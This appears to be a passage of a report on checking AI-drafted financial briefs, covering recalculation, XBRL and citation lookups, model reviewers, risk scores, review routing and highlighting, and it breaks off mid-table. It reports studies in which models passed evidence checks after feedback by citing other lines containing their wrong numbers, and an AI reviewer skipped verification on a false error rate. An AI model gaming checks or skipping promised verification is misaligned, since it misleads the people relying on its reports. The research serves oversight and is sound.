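The argument proves less than it seems to, because its assumptions already make each kind of effort proportional to the size of the task. Liang calls the algebra "essentially bookkeeping" for this reason. Effort can also grow in proportion to the task and still be very small. In Liang's simulation, an AI that correctly inferred 99% of what people wanted cut their effort by 94%. For someone with one page to write, that reduction matters far more than whether two pages would take twice as long.

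Automatic checks can't remove the need for people to specify what they want in a draft. By a department's tenth brief, the system may have learned from the first nine which years, definitions and layout to use, but somebody still has to tell it what the manager wants to know this time.

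## Automatic checks before a person reads

Software can check a draft before the analyst opens it. Some checks give a definite answer, such as whether a margin equals operating income divided by revenue. Others give only an opinion, which somebody then has to check. The table lists the kinds of check from most to least conclusive.

| Check | What it can find in the brief | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
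| Recalculation and tests | A margin that doesn't follow from its inputs | Two inputs from the same wrong column |
| Database lookup | A figure that differs from the company's official one | A request for the wrong year |
| Comparison with a source | A figure that isn't on the page the model cites | A genuine figure from the wrong column |
| A second model's opinion | Any of these, or a missing caveat | Possibly any of these, because a clean review rules nothing out |

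### Recalculating the figures

Software can recalculate the brief's operating margins only if the analyst tells the model to attach a table of every number it used, including operating income. A few lines of code can then redo each division and check whether the company described as the most profitable has the highest margin. Programmers do much the same when they run tests on code.

The result is as certain as arithmetic, but the check covers only the relationships that somebody wrote down. It can't catch the error when both inputs to a margin come from the nine-month column.

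A full set of accounts has more relationships to test. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) lists several. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the cash flow statement and balance sheet must show the same cash balance. A rule can expose a wrong figure only if it links that figure to another, and the brief has few such links.

Panda took the financial statements of 43 large US companies, made copies with one altered number each, and asked language models to look for errors using a checklist of relationships between the numbers. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model reported an error in 95% to 100% of the statements that had none. One run raised no false alarms, but because it covered only 43 clean statements, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%. That run found every error when the numbers were exact and 79% when they were rounded, as they are in published accounts.

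### What false alarms cost

Suppose ten of the department's 200 briefs are defective, and a checker flags 90% of defective briefs and 10% of sound ones. It will flag nine defective briefs and 19 sound ones, so only nine of its 28 flags, or 32%, will be correct.

In general,

share of flags that are right = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*),

where *q* is the error rate, *d* is the share of defective drafts that the checker flags and *f* is the share of sound drafts that it flags. The answer depends heavily on how often the drafts are wrong.

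| Error rate | Defective briefs in 200 | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 26 | 23.4 | 17.4 | 57% |
| 5% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% |

When the drafting model improves, a larger share of the same checker's flags are therefore false. At a 1% error rate, the analyst sees 11 false alarms for every real defect. People tend to miss rare errors, and an analyst who has dismissed ten flags in a row may dismiss a real one too.

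Whether the flags save time depends on what the department did before. Comparing all 200 briefs with the filings takes 150 hours, while comparing only the 28 flagged ones takes 21 hours and misses one defective brief. If nobody checked the briefs before, those 21 hours are extra work. If the analyst still compares every brief, the flags save no time. Flags are much quicker to deal with if they show which figure is suspect. At five minutes each, the analyst could settle all 28 in under two and a half hours.

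### Looking up figures and references

US-listed companies tag the figures in their filings in a machine-readable format called XBRL. Each tag records the item, the period and the unit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission publishes the tagged figures in a database that software can query. A program can look up a company's net income for the 2025 financial year and compare it with the figure in the brief, which catches the nine-month error that recalculation misses.

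The lookup works only where the tags fit the question. Of the 50 companies that Panda started with, seven dropped out because they used non-standard tags or lacked key items. An "adjusted" operating margin has no standard tag. Somebody also has to enter the year the manager meant. If the analyst misunderstood that, the draft and the lookup will both use the wrong year, so the check will miss the error.

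References are harder to look up than company accounts because no single database lists every publication. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on 2,526 references, some genuine and others invented or altered. It estimates that about 2% of the references in papers submitted to conferences are bad. At that rate, 1,000 references would include 20 bad ones, and the paper's main results imply the following.

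| Checker | Bad references caught, of 20 | Sound references flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the publication's ID number only | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 |
| Rule-based tool | 16 | 50 |
| Rule-based tool, then Sonnet 4.6 for undecided cases | 20 | 36 |

The rule-based tool caught almost as many bad references as GPT-5.1 and raised an eighth as many false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more but raised three times as many false alarms. With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more bad references but was no more precise, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match.

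Genuine papers are often missing from one database or another. Kim and colleagues ran the same lookups in three databases and changed only the rule for flagging a reference. Flagging every reference missing from at least one database wrongly flagged 73% of sound references. Flagging only those missing from all three cut that to 5%, but caught only 25% of bad references, because an altered reference to a real paper still matches on its title. By also checking for contradictions, such as the wrong authors, the rule-based tool catches 82% of bad references and wrongly flags about 5% of sound ones.

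Models have particular trouble with recent papers. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, probably because many of those papers appeared after its training data ended. Models newer than those in the table may do better. The rule-based tool's results are a best case because Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the benchmark.

In the most accurate arrangement, the rule-based tool settled 882 of 1,119 references by itself and passed only the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6. This gave the model fewer chances to wrongly flag a sound reference.

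Conferences have had the same difficulty. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, used an automatic checker that had "a significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed every paper with flagged references before the conference rejected any. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, also had experts check every flag, and found more than 100 accepted papers citing work that doesn't exist.

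These checks created work for people but also found defects that people would otherwise have missed. ICLR received 19,525 submissions, too many for its staff to look up every reference by hand.

A lookup shows whether a source exists but not whether it supports the sentence citing it, so a lookup would have caught only some of the errors in the Lexos briefs.

### Matching a figure to its source

When no tag is available, a program can prompt the drafting model for evidence and check it. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tried this with ten small open models, which an organisation can run on its own computers. The models answered 1,000 questions about 90 recent US filings. For each number, they had to name the page and quote the words around it. A program then checked that it could read the answer, that the model had received the named page, that the quote was on that page, and that the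 quote contained the number.

Depending on the model and set-up, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 passed all four checks but were wrong. With the basic set-up, 57% of these had the wrong scale or unit, and another 30% came from the wrong period or column on the correct line. In one case, the model accurately quoted a line of four numbers from Bank of America's accounts and reported 2,874 as a loss, but the correct answer was 3,145, in the next column.

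For the most accurate model, about 4.7% of the answers that passed were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, a brief whose nine figures had all passed would still have a 35% chance of containing a wrong one. The real risk should be lower, because the brief's figures come from the main financial statements. The same model correctly answered 94% of questions about current figures in those statements, compared with 58% for numbers in running text. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the check still couldn't detect a figure taken from the wrong column.

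When Nandula told the models which check they had failed and asked for another answer, accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points. But the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and it rose significantly for four models. A model can pass the check by finding another line that happens to contain its wrong number.

Nandula suggests that models should also quote the column heading and the statement of units. For the brief, a program could then reject any quote from a column headed "nine months ended". Software could then test for one of the most common errors, which a person otherwise has to notice.

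### Asking a model to review the draft

Checking a draft against formulas or database entries can't catch some defects, such as a missing caveat about the sale of a factory. To look for these, a department can give a language model the draft, perhaps with the filings and the original request, and ask it to list any problems. The model writes its comments the same way it would write a draft, so it can miss a real defect or describe one that isn't there.

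In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It paid people to hide bugs in the code and rank critiques of the result, then trained the model to write critiques that people would rank highly. The model caught more of the hidden bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers who started from its comments and edited them caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

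Those critics saw only short pieces of code, and OpenAI later judged them unsuitable for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that followed, which can open a whole project and run the code. OpenAI deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth showing if

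chance it is right × cost it saves > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × harm from a false alarm.

Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to check a comment about a margin, and the comment would save two hours if correct. The comment is worth showing if it has more than about a 4% chance of being right, provided a false alarm does no further harm. A comment about a clumsy sentence may not be worth showing even if it is certainly right, because it may save less time than it takes to check.

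OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure how many comments were correct, since developers may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

The evidence on reviews of prose is less encouraging. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on research papers containing 145 planted errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted a table. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when told to compare the abstract with the tables and the text with the figures. An instruction to compare each period with its column heading should therefore work better than a request to "check this brief", although the models in the study missed most errors even with specific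 instructions. Half of the reviews based on text alone also described figures that the model had never received.

### A fresh session

The model that wrote a draft can also review it. If it does so in the same conversation, its input still includes everything that led to the draft, which may steer it towards the same conclusions. Opening a new session removes that material.

Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The F1 score in the table combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that were right. A perfect review scores 100%.

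| Review | Errors found | Comments that were right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session with only the draft | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

Review in a fresh session clearly worked better than a second review in the original session. It did only slightly better than a single review in the original session, and that difference could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that this difference was also significant, but Song withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unreliable records.

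Even the clear result is harder to interpret because the original sessions reviewed the Korean drafts in Korean, while the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English. Using a fresh session for a second review seems reasonable, since it takes almost no extra effort. But all four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors, and more than two thirds of their comments matched no planted error. Some of those comments may have identified other real defects.

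A review of this kind can still be useful before a person reads the draft. At a summer research programme for mathematics students in Duluth, Minnesota, an AI editor commented on papers before the human editors read them. Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026) report in *All Quiet on the AI Front* that the papers were noticeably better when they reached the human editors. In at least one case, the AI editor found a gap in a proof that a person might have taken weeks to discover. These are the organisers' impressions of a group of ten students. Some students stopped revising for themselves and instead asked an AI to list errors, made the changes it suggested and repeated this until it reported none.

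### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on almost the same brief as the analyst's. The brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and the reviewer could look up any of the nine figures in the companies' accounts. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each error it let through as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

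Lijo planted errors in 30% of 40 drafts. When the instructions stated the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they put it at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Measured in the instructions' units, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later losses.

The reviewing model corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. It failed because it did the sum in its instructions with a false number, 3%. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the number as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure. A department could avoid the problem by requiring all nine lookups every time. Ordinary software could then do most of them without a model.

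Lijo also examined 140 briefs with no planted errors, written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. None contained a mistake. At the 13% error rate this example has assumed so far, about 18 would have been wrong. That rate came from longer investment memos, and it is probably far too high for a current model asked precisely for three standard items from one named quarter. By the rule of three, the true rate for briefs like Lijo's could be as high as 2.1%.

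The review was a waste because the drafts had so few errors. On 20 of them, the reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. Having Haiku write the briefs and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone, and Sonnet's own briefs had no errors either.

### When a person sees the AI's opinion

A model's opinion can also change what a person notices when making the final decision. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, while others asked whether an AI system was being deceptive or planning something unsafe. People answered alone or with one of two kinds of help, and the majority answer among three people counted as the human answer.

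In one form of help, a Claude Sonnet model suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, a Gemini model split the question into parts, filled in those for which its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person.

| Accuracy of people's answers | Suggested answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
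| All questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Questions the AI got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on questions the AI got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Splitting the question raised overall accuracy by two points, but people correctly answered far fewer of the questions the AI got wrong. Those questions matter most for oversight, since a person who agrees with a correct AI adds nothing to its answer. The share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% without help to about 7% with Sonnet's suggestions.

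Showing alternatives didn't protect people from the AI's errors. When the model's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time on two of the eight sets of questions, even though they couldn't see which was the top answer. When questions came in parts, people often had little left to answer. On questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts.

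Shi and colleagues didn't run a randomised comparison, so the study can't prove that the help caused the change. They also defined the AI's mistakes by answers it gave separately, which may have differed from the advice people saw. The participants were online workers answering unfamiliar questions, and an analyst who knows the companies might be better at resisting bad advice. Still, the drop was large with both kinds of help.

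The analyst could reduce the risk by reading the brief and marking anything doubtful before opening the model's comments. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this but haven't tried it.

### Which checks save the analyst work

An automatic check saves work if the analyst can skip a step whenever the draft passes. A tag lookup meets that condition for revenue, net income and operating income. If it covers all three companies, it could replace most of the 45-minute comparison. The analyst would still confirm the year and the definition of the margin, and read the page for missing caveats. Recalculation saves less time because it replaces only the arithmetic, but it produces almost no false alarms if its rules are correct.

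When software matches a quote to its page, the analyst no longer has to search the filing for the number, but still has to check the column and the units, at least until software can check those too.

A model's review usually adds another output to check. In Song's test, a fresh session produced about three comments per document that matched no planted error. At five minutes each, the analyst would spend 15 minutes on them and still have to check the whole document, because the review missed most of the planted errors. The review is worth that time for defects that no more reliable check can find, such as the unmentioned factory sale, but there is little reason to ask a model whether a revenue figure is right when a program can look it up.

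Even a lookup needs an occasional check by hand. If someone has linked "revenue" to the wrong tag, the program may let the same mistake through in every brief, and the drafts will look more thoroughly checked than they are.

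## Choosing what a person reviews

Even after automatic checks have caught some errors, a department may not have time to review every draft. It can send only some whole drafts to a reviewer, such as 40 of a month's 200 briefs. It can also select passages within a draft, for example by highlighting two of a brief's nine figures for the analyst to compare with the filings.

### When a review is worth its time

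A review saves time only if the draft has a defect and the reviewer finds it. A department should therefore review a draft when

estimated chance of a defect × chance the reviewer finds it × cost avoided > cost of review.

Suppose a review takes nine minutes and finds 80% of defects. In Lijo's example, an escaped defect costs 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, so finding a defect avoids 590 minutes. The review is worth its time if the chance of a defect is above

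9 ÷ (0.8 × 590) = 1.9%.

If 5% of the briefs are defective and the department knows nothing else about them, it should review them all. Routing saves time only when the department can identify briefs with less than a 1.9% risk of being defective.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped defect wastes only 60 minutes, finding it saves 50, and the threshold rises to 22.5%. If the brief goes to a client and a mistake would waste 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. A simple rule such as "review everything that goes to a client" can therefore work well without any estimate of which drafts are wrong.

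Reviewers can also introduce errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording how often they change a correct output unnecessarily, as well as how often they catch or miss an error. If reviewers put a mistake into one in every 200 sound briefs, and each such mistake takes up 600 minutes, the effective time per review rises by about three minutes. The threshold then rises from 1.9% to 2.5%.

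When the department doesn't have time for every worthwhile review, it has to rank the drafts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the ranking should take account of whether a reviewer could fix the error, how much harm it would do and how long the review would take. They tested this on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong, when only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking by risk alone and ranking with the other factors included both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But the available evidence supported a definite correction for about 43 answers in the risk-only queue, compared with 102 in the queue that used the other factors.

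Despite that gain, the fuller formula left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because it favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct. The test also had no human reviewers and gave no credit for stopping an answer that nobody could repair. In an office, a reviewer who can't fix a doubtful brief can still hold it back, so difficult errors deserve more attention than they got in this test.

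### Three ways to review 200 briefs

Suppose ten of the 200 briefs are defective. The department can review all 200, pick 40 at random, or review the 40 with the highest risk scores, which include seven of the defective ones. The table uses the same assumptions as before: nine minutes a review, an 80% chance of finding a defect if there is one, and 590 minutes avoided for each defect found.

| Policy | Review time | Defects found | Defects that escape | Net time saved |
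|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 | 30 h | 8 | 2 | 48.7 h |
| Review a random 40 | 6 h | 1.6 | 8.4 | 9.7 h |
| Review the 40 riskiest | 6 h | 5.6 | 4.4 | 49.1 h |

Reviewing the 40 riskiest briefs takes a fifth of the reviewers' time and saves slightly more time overall than reviewing everything, but it lets through more than twice as many defects. The two policies save almost the same amount of time overall because the other 160 briefs contain three defects, or 1.9%, which is right at the threshold.

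Small changes in the assumptions would therefore change the choice. If the 40 riskiest briefs contained six defects instead of seven, reviewing everything would save about seven hours more than reviewing only those 40. If each escaped defect took up 1,200 minutes instead of 600, reviewing everything would save about 24 hours more, even if the 40 contained seven defects. The case for routing is stronger if the reviewers don't have 30 hours to spare, because they would then be choosing between the two sets of 40, which is easy.

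### Looking at the drafts nobody flagged

A department that reviews only the riskiest briefs learns nothing about the others. If the supplier updated the model and the risk scores stopped working, reviewers would find fewer defects among the 40 briefs they see, but the same would happen if the drafts had improved. The department can tell which has happened only by also reviewing a random sample of the briefs with low scores.

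One month's sample doesn't reveal much. If 160 unflagged briefs contain three defects, a random 40 of them have a 42% chance of containing none. If reviewers catch 80% of defects, the department would need about 200 clean samples to show, by the rule of three, that the defect rate among unflagged briefs is below 1.9%. At 20 a month, that takes ten months. Reviewers also tend to miss rare errors, so the full 45-minute comparison with the filings makes sense for these samples.

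Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends including the kinds of case where the scores are most likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix. Suppose the unflagged pile has 20 briefs on banks and 140 on retailers. The department checks all 20 bank briefs and 20 of the retailer briefs, and finds two defects among the banks and none among the retailers. The weighted estimate is two defects in 160 briefs, or 1.25%. The unweighted rate, two in 40 or 5%, is too high because banks make up half the sample but only an eighth of the pile.

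### Where risk scores come from

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and software can average these probabilities into a score for the whole answer. A department can also ask the model how sure it is, ask a second model to judge the answer, or generate several answers and see whether they agree. If people have marked enough past answers right or wrong, the department can use them to train a separate estimator. Some estimators use only the question and answer, while others, called *probes*, use the numbers inside the model.

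Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared most of these methods on 10,705 questions. Almost all the questions asked for a fact from a short passage, and a very small open model answered 81% correctly. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns show how many answers could skip review if 95% of the unreviewed answers had to be correct.

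| Source of the score | Ranking score | Could skip review | Could skip review, unfamiliar question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Estimators that read only text | 0.80 | 9.0% to 22.7% | 0.4% at most |
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Model as judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Model's own stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

With the probe, people would review 38% of the answers and see about five in six errors. On six sets of questions that the probe wasn't trained on, they would have to review 79%. The model also got more of those questions wrong, which explains part of the increase. Even so, an estimator trained on briefs about retailers could save much less work on briefs about banks.

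The poor results for self-assessment may not apply to current models, because one very small model gave the answers, rated its own confidence and acted as the judge. But probes also did well with somewhat larger models on questions about financial documents. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), reviewing the 20% of answers with the lowest probe scores caught 7.5 percentage points more of one model's errors, and 12 points more of another's, than choosing answers by the models' own estimates of whether they were right. For a third model, whose outputs contained good signals of its errors, the probe did no better than a combination of those signals.

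Most offices couldn't use a probe with ChatGPT or Claude because suppliers don't give customers access to the numbers inside the model. A text-only estimator can be used with any model, but the department would have to mark many past drafts to train it.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often outputs with that score are right or wrong. Among briefs with an estimated 5% risk, about 5% should be defective. The 1.9% rule needs calibrated scores, because a brief with a stated risk of 1% might otherwise have a real risk of 10%. Picking the 40 riskiest briefs requires only that the scores rank the briefs correctly.

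A calibrated risk score can still be useless for choosing which drafts to review. If 5% of briefs are defective, a system that gives every brief a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the defective briefs from the rest. The model's stated confidence had much the same problem in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment. It was off by only seven percentage points on average, but it took only eight different values and barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

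The probe's scores were off by 22 points, mostly because they were too low. A simple rescaling, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, cut the error to less than one point without changing the order of the answers. This kind of rescaling cannot fix a bad order, so a department comparing scoring tools should look first at how many defects turn up among the drafts with the worst scores.

### The same threshold with a different set-up

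Changing the prompt can change which outputs reach a reviewer, even if accuracy stays the same. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, now an old model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. The study compared eight set-ups that a public body might reasonably choose, which differed, for example, in whether they included worked examples. Their accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

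Yorke then applied the same routing rule to all eight, sending an output to a person if its score was below 0.99. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. A department with 200 drafts would therefore review between two and 82 of them.

With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and 83.6% of the unflagged ones matched the human label, compared with 69.6% of all outputs. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the unflagged outputs matched the human label, compared with 68.5% of all outputs. A test of average accuracy wouldn't have revealed that the routing had almost stopped working.

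Part of the reason may be how the software extracted the score. It took the highest probability of any valid topic code at one chosen point in the output. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer, so the score may have had little to do with it. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. Alves and Vermeersch saw a similar effect when they averaged word probabilities over the entire output, including formatting, instead of just the answer. The ranking score fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

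Agreement between the set-ups wasn't a reliable guide either. All eight gave the same label to 908 questions, but for 191 of those the label differed from the human one. A rule that sent only disputed questions to a person would have missed just over half of the default set-up's mismatches. Some of the human labels may have been debatable, but *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a tool for marking uncertain passages, also warns that a model can make the same confident mistake every time it answers. If three drafts of the brief all take revenue from the nine-month column, comparing them won't reveal the error.

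Yorke's study shows why a department should rerun its routing rule on a batch of marked drafts whenever it changes the prompt, the model or the software that reads the score. The 37 UK and EU policy documents that Yorke examined call for testing and human oversight, but they don't consistently call for organisations to report how their routing behaves. Yorke didn't observe any reviewers, so the study can't show how many errors they would have caught.

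### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some statistical methods set a threshold for skipping review, with a guarantee that the error rate among unreviewed outputs will stay below a chosen limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes one approach. The department scores a batch of past drafts and marks each one right or wrong. It starts with a strict threshold that lets few drafts skip review, then loosens it step by step. At each step, it adds a safety margin to the observed error rate among the drafts that would skip review. It stops when the total exceeds the limit and keeps the last threshold that passed.

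In the standard version, the margin is

√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of drafts that would skip review and δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the promise fails. With 200 such drafts and δ at 5%, the margin is 9.6 percentage points. Even if none of the 200 had a defect, the method could promise only an error rate below 9.6%. Promising 1.9% would take about 5,100 clean drafts. This margin is very cautious when errors are rare; the rule of three gives the same limit after about 160 clean drafts.

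Like any audit, the method also works only if the marks are correct and later drafts resemble the marked ones. Because the limit applies to the average, all the errors could be in drafts for one client.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not assume future drafts will resemble past ones. The method sends a person every output whose confidence score falls below a threshold, along with a random share of the rest, and adjusts the threshold as reviews come in. It limits the share of the AI's errors that nobody reviews.

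Suppose the limit on unreviewed defects is 20% and reviewers spot-check one in ten of the high-confidence drafts. For each defect they find there, the pile probably contains about ten, so the method raises the confidence threshold sharply and sends more drafts for review. A defect found among the low-confidence drafts lowers the threshold slightly, because the scores had correctly marked that draft for review. The first adjustment is 35 times as large as the second, so over time the two balance when about 20% of defects go unreviewed.

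This balance can take a long time to reach. The gap between the actual share and the 20% limit is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ number of errors so far,

where η (eta) sets the size of the adjustments and γ (gamma) is the share of spot-checks. With η at 0.05 and γ at 0.1, the gap is at most 30 divided by the number of errors. After one month and ten defective briefs, that promises nothing at all. Narrowing the gap to three percentage points would take 1,000 defective briefs, or more than eight years of work for this department. The method suits a system that makes thousands of decisions a day much better.

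It also assumes that reviewers correct every error they are sent. If they catch only 80% of those, 36% of all errors escape, because nobody reviews 20% and reviewers miss another 16%.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

The best evidence on highlighting comes from translation. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on a tool trained on past errors, the translation model's own uncertainty, or edits by a panel of three translators, where anything changed by at least two of them was marked.

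No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those with highlights took longer on the medical abstracts than they later did without them, some twice as long. On the social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators may stop to check a highlighted technical term in a medical text, while they can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a social media post.

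Highlights did seem to help with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13, such as swapped numbers and missing negations. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages, yet translators still left 40% of them uncorrected.

The trained tool failed to highlight three of the planted errors in either language, so these errors provide a small test of what happens when an error is not highlighted.

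| Error the trained tool didn't highlight | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with the tool's highlights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Added information | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong acronym, one text | 0% | 25% |
| Wrong acronym, another text | 17% | 33% |

The results don't settle whether highlights make people less careful with unmarked text. The drop for the added information is consistent with that, but the other two errors showed the opposite change, and each percentage comes from only six translators.

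Most translators didn't think the highlights helped. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Some noticed errors that the highlights had missed, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. Checking everything is a sensible response to an unreliable tool, but it removes any saving in time.

A 2024 experiment used highlights to deliberately slow people down. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes how researchers at the consulting firm Accenture turned ChatGPT's text into two short company profiles, a task much like the analyst's brief. The experiment had 140 participants, according to Fortune (2024). One group saw possible errors highlighted in orange and missing information listed in blue. A second group also saw purple highlights on text that matched the prompt or other sources, and a third saw no highlights.

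| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first profile | – | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second profile | – | not significant | 61% |

People without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first profile and 10% more in the second than people with highlights. Marking the text that was probably right added a lot of time and didn't help people find more omissions. It seems better to mark only what needs attention.

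Highlighting would probably work less well in a real product than in this experiment, because people helped to prepare the highlights and a fully automatic tool would make more mistakes. The researchers also planted errors outside the highlights, but the article doesn't report how many of those errors participants caught. In a follow-up survey, the groups gave almost the same answers about how aware they were of AI errors. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, one of the researchers, says this suggests that people overestimate their ability to spot errors.

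Other forms of highlighting can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with a language model's help. Marking individual words as uncertain led them to agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may reasonably assume somebody has checked the unmarked text, so a highlighting tool should tell them that nobody has.

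For the brief, highlights save time only if the analyst can safely skip the other figures. Suppose each of the nine figures has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, and a tool highlights two. As before, a five-minute comparison is worth making if the figure's chance of being wrong is above 0.85%. If 70% of wrong figures are highlighted, each of the other seven has about a 0.6% chance of being wrong, so the analyst can skip them and save 35 minutes. If only half are highlighted, that chance is nearly 1%, and the analyst should still compare all nine.

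## Making a draft quicker to check

Highlights can show the analyst which figures to check, but checking one against a filing still takes five minutes. That time covers several steps, and different tools shorten different ones: finding the claim in the draft, finding the line in the filing that should support it, comparing the two and, if they differ, correcting the draft.

| Step | Why it is slow | What could shorten it |
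|---|---|---|
| Finding the claim | One sentence can hold several claims, and a new version can differ from the old one anywhere | Marked changes, lists of requirements and assumptions |
| Finding the source | A filing contains hundreds of numbers | Links to exact passages, values inserted by reference, saved web pages |
| Comparing the two | The period, definition and units all have to match | Column headings and units beside the figure, a list of assumptions |
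| Making the repair | The checker needs the right value and has to update whatever depends on it | Suggested repairs, evidence that the checker can edit |

### The brief with and without links

Here is the brief as plain text, with invented companies and figures:

> Alder had revenue of $14.2 billion last year, net income of $1.1 billion and an operating margin of 12.4%. Birch had revenue of $9.6 billion, net income of $0.7 billion and an operating margin of 10.8%. Cedar had revenue of $6.3 billion, net income of $0.5 billion and an operating margin of 11.9%. Alder was the most profitable of the three.

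To check it, the analyst has to open three companies' filings and search each one. In a linked version, clicking a figure opens the filing at the line the figure came from. The nine links would lead here:

| Figure in the brief | Line in the filing ($ million) | Column heading |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, revenue | Total revenue 14,203 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
| Alder, net income | Net income 1,118 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
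| Alder, operating margin | Operating income 1,761 ÷ total revenue 14,203 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
| Birch, revenue | Net sales 9,604 | Nine months to 30 September 2025 |
| Birch, net income | Net income 712 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
| Birch, operating margin | Operating income 1,388 ÷ net sales 12,850 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
| Cedar, revenue | Revenue 6,310 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
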